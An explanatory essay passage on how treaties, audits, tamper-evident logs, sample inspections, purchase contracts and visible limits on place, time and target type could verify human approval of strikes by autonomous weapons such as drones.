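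Observing real attacks helps only a little. Anews notes that public information does not always establish how much humans were involved in a particular attack. If a drone hits a lorry while jamming blocks all radio signals, the pilot may have marked the lorry before losing the link, or the drone may have chosen it, and the wreckage would probably look the same. The rate of attacks can be better evidence. If 200 drones hit different targets within a minute and a force has only ten pilots, each pilot would have had an average of three seconds per target. That would be strong evidence that the pilots did not carefully approve each target during the attack, though they might have approved a list beforehand.

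The fear that a rival will secretly drop human approval is a serious problem for a treaty, but it does not make a ban pointless. States banned blinding laser weapons in 1995 without creating an inspection system, and armies have rarely been accused of using them. However, those lasers offered only a modest advantage, and an army might gain much more by letting thousands of drones choose their own targets.

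### Logs and inspections

A weapon's log could record its mode and the software it was running, as well as the operator's decisions. A computer can calculate a short code, called a hash, from each day's log, and changing any entry later would change the code. If the army gave an outside body the code each day, that body would learn nothing about the operations but could later check that a log was the original. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a scheme of this kind for an autonomous weapons treaty in 2013.

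This would show that nobody had altered the log afterwards, but not that the army's entries were accurate to begin with. The army could leave out a strike or have a program press the approval button. Inspectors would therefore have to start with attacks they knew about from satellite pictures, hospitals or witnesses, and ask the army for the matching entries.

Inspectors could check a random sample of strikes instead of every one. If 5 percent of strikes lacked approval, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. If only 1 percent lacked approval, the chance would fall to about 45 percent, and inspectors would need a sample of about 300 to bring it back to 95 percent.

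Few armies would let foreign inspectors see such records during a war. Domestic inspectors with security clearance are more realistic, and the audit of the Pentagon's AI projects shows that Congress can get some answers. But that audit relied heavily on what officials said about their own projects. To check human control, auditors would need the records themselves and the power to choose which attacks to examine.

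### Conditions on the purchase

A government can also demand evidence before it pays. In October 2026 the Pentagon issued contract templates that require AI suppliers to document how their language models meet the administration's standards of truthfulness and political neutrality. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* reports that the White House policy behind the templates requires agencies to prepare to end a contract if the supplier refuses to correct a violation. Similar terms could require approval logs, or a weapon that will not fire without a second officer's code.

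The weakness of requiring human control through contract terms is that the department buying the system is also the organisation the terms are supposed to restrain. It can drop a term as easily as it added it, unless Congress makes the funding conditional on that term.

The Pentagon is trying to shorten its reviews of weapons that stop drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 order that says lawyers should finish reviewing such a weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need. The services also may not repeat a safety review for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. There are good reasons to hurry when drones are attacking a base, and these weapons are mostly aimed at machines. But a small software change could remove the human approval step from a weapon that had already passed its review.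 A rule on human control should count any change to that step as material, however small.

### Limits that outsiders can see

Enforcing some restrictions depends less on knowing what happened at the operator's screen. A state could allow autonomous weapons to attack only missiles and drones, keep them out of towns, or make them shut down after a short time. These limits also reduce the number of unforeseen situations the weapons encounter. If we multiply area by time, a weapon that patrols one square kilometre for ten minutes covers one six-thousandth as much as one that patrols 100 square kilometres for ten hours. If civilians appear at the same rate everywhere, the first weapon will encounter far fewer of them.

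Limits on where a weapon may attack are fairly easy to check, because witnesses can report where an attack happened. Limits on the type of target are harder to check, since a dead civilian may have been the target or may have been standing near it. Time limits are easy to check if the weapon's battery runs out after 20 minutes, but not if the only limit is a software timer. In surveillance, passers-by can see where the police have parked a camera van and how long it stays, but they can't see how carefully the officers treat its alerts.

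A rule that bans autonomous weapons from certain places is hard to enforce because outsiders often cannot tell whether a weapon used there was acting autonomously. A stricter rule would ban a whole type of weapon from an area, such as small armed drones over a city, whether or not a pilot controls them. Anyone who filmed one there would have evidence of a violation. But armies would also have to give up some weapons that people control, and a force that relies on piloted drones to defend its own cities would be unlikely to agree.
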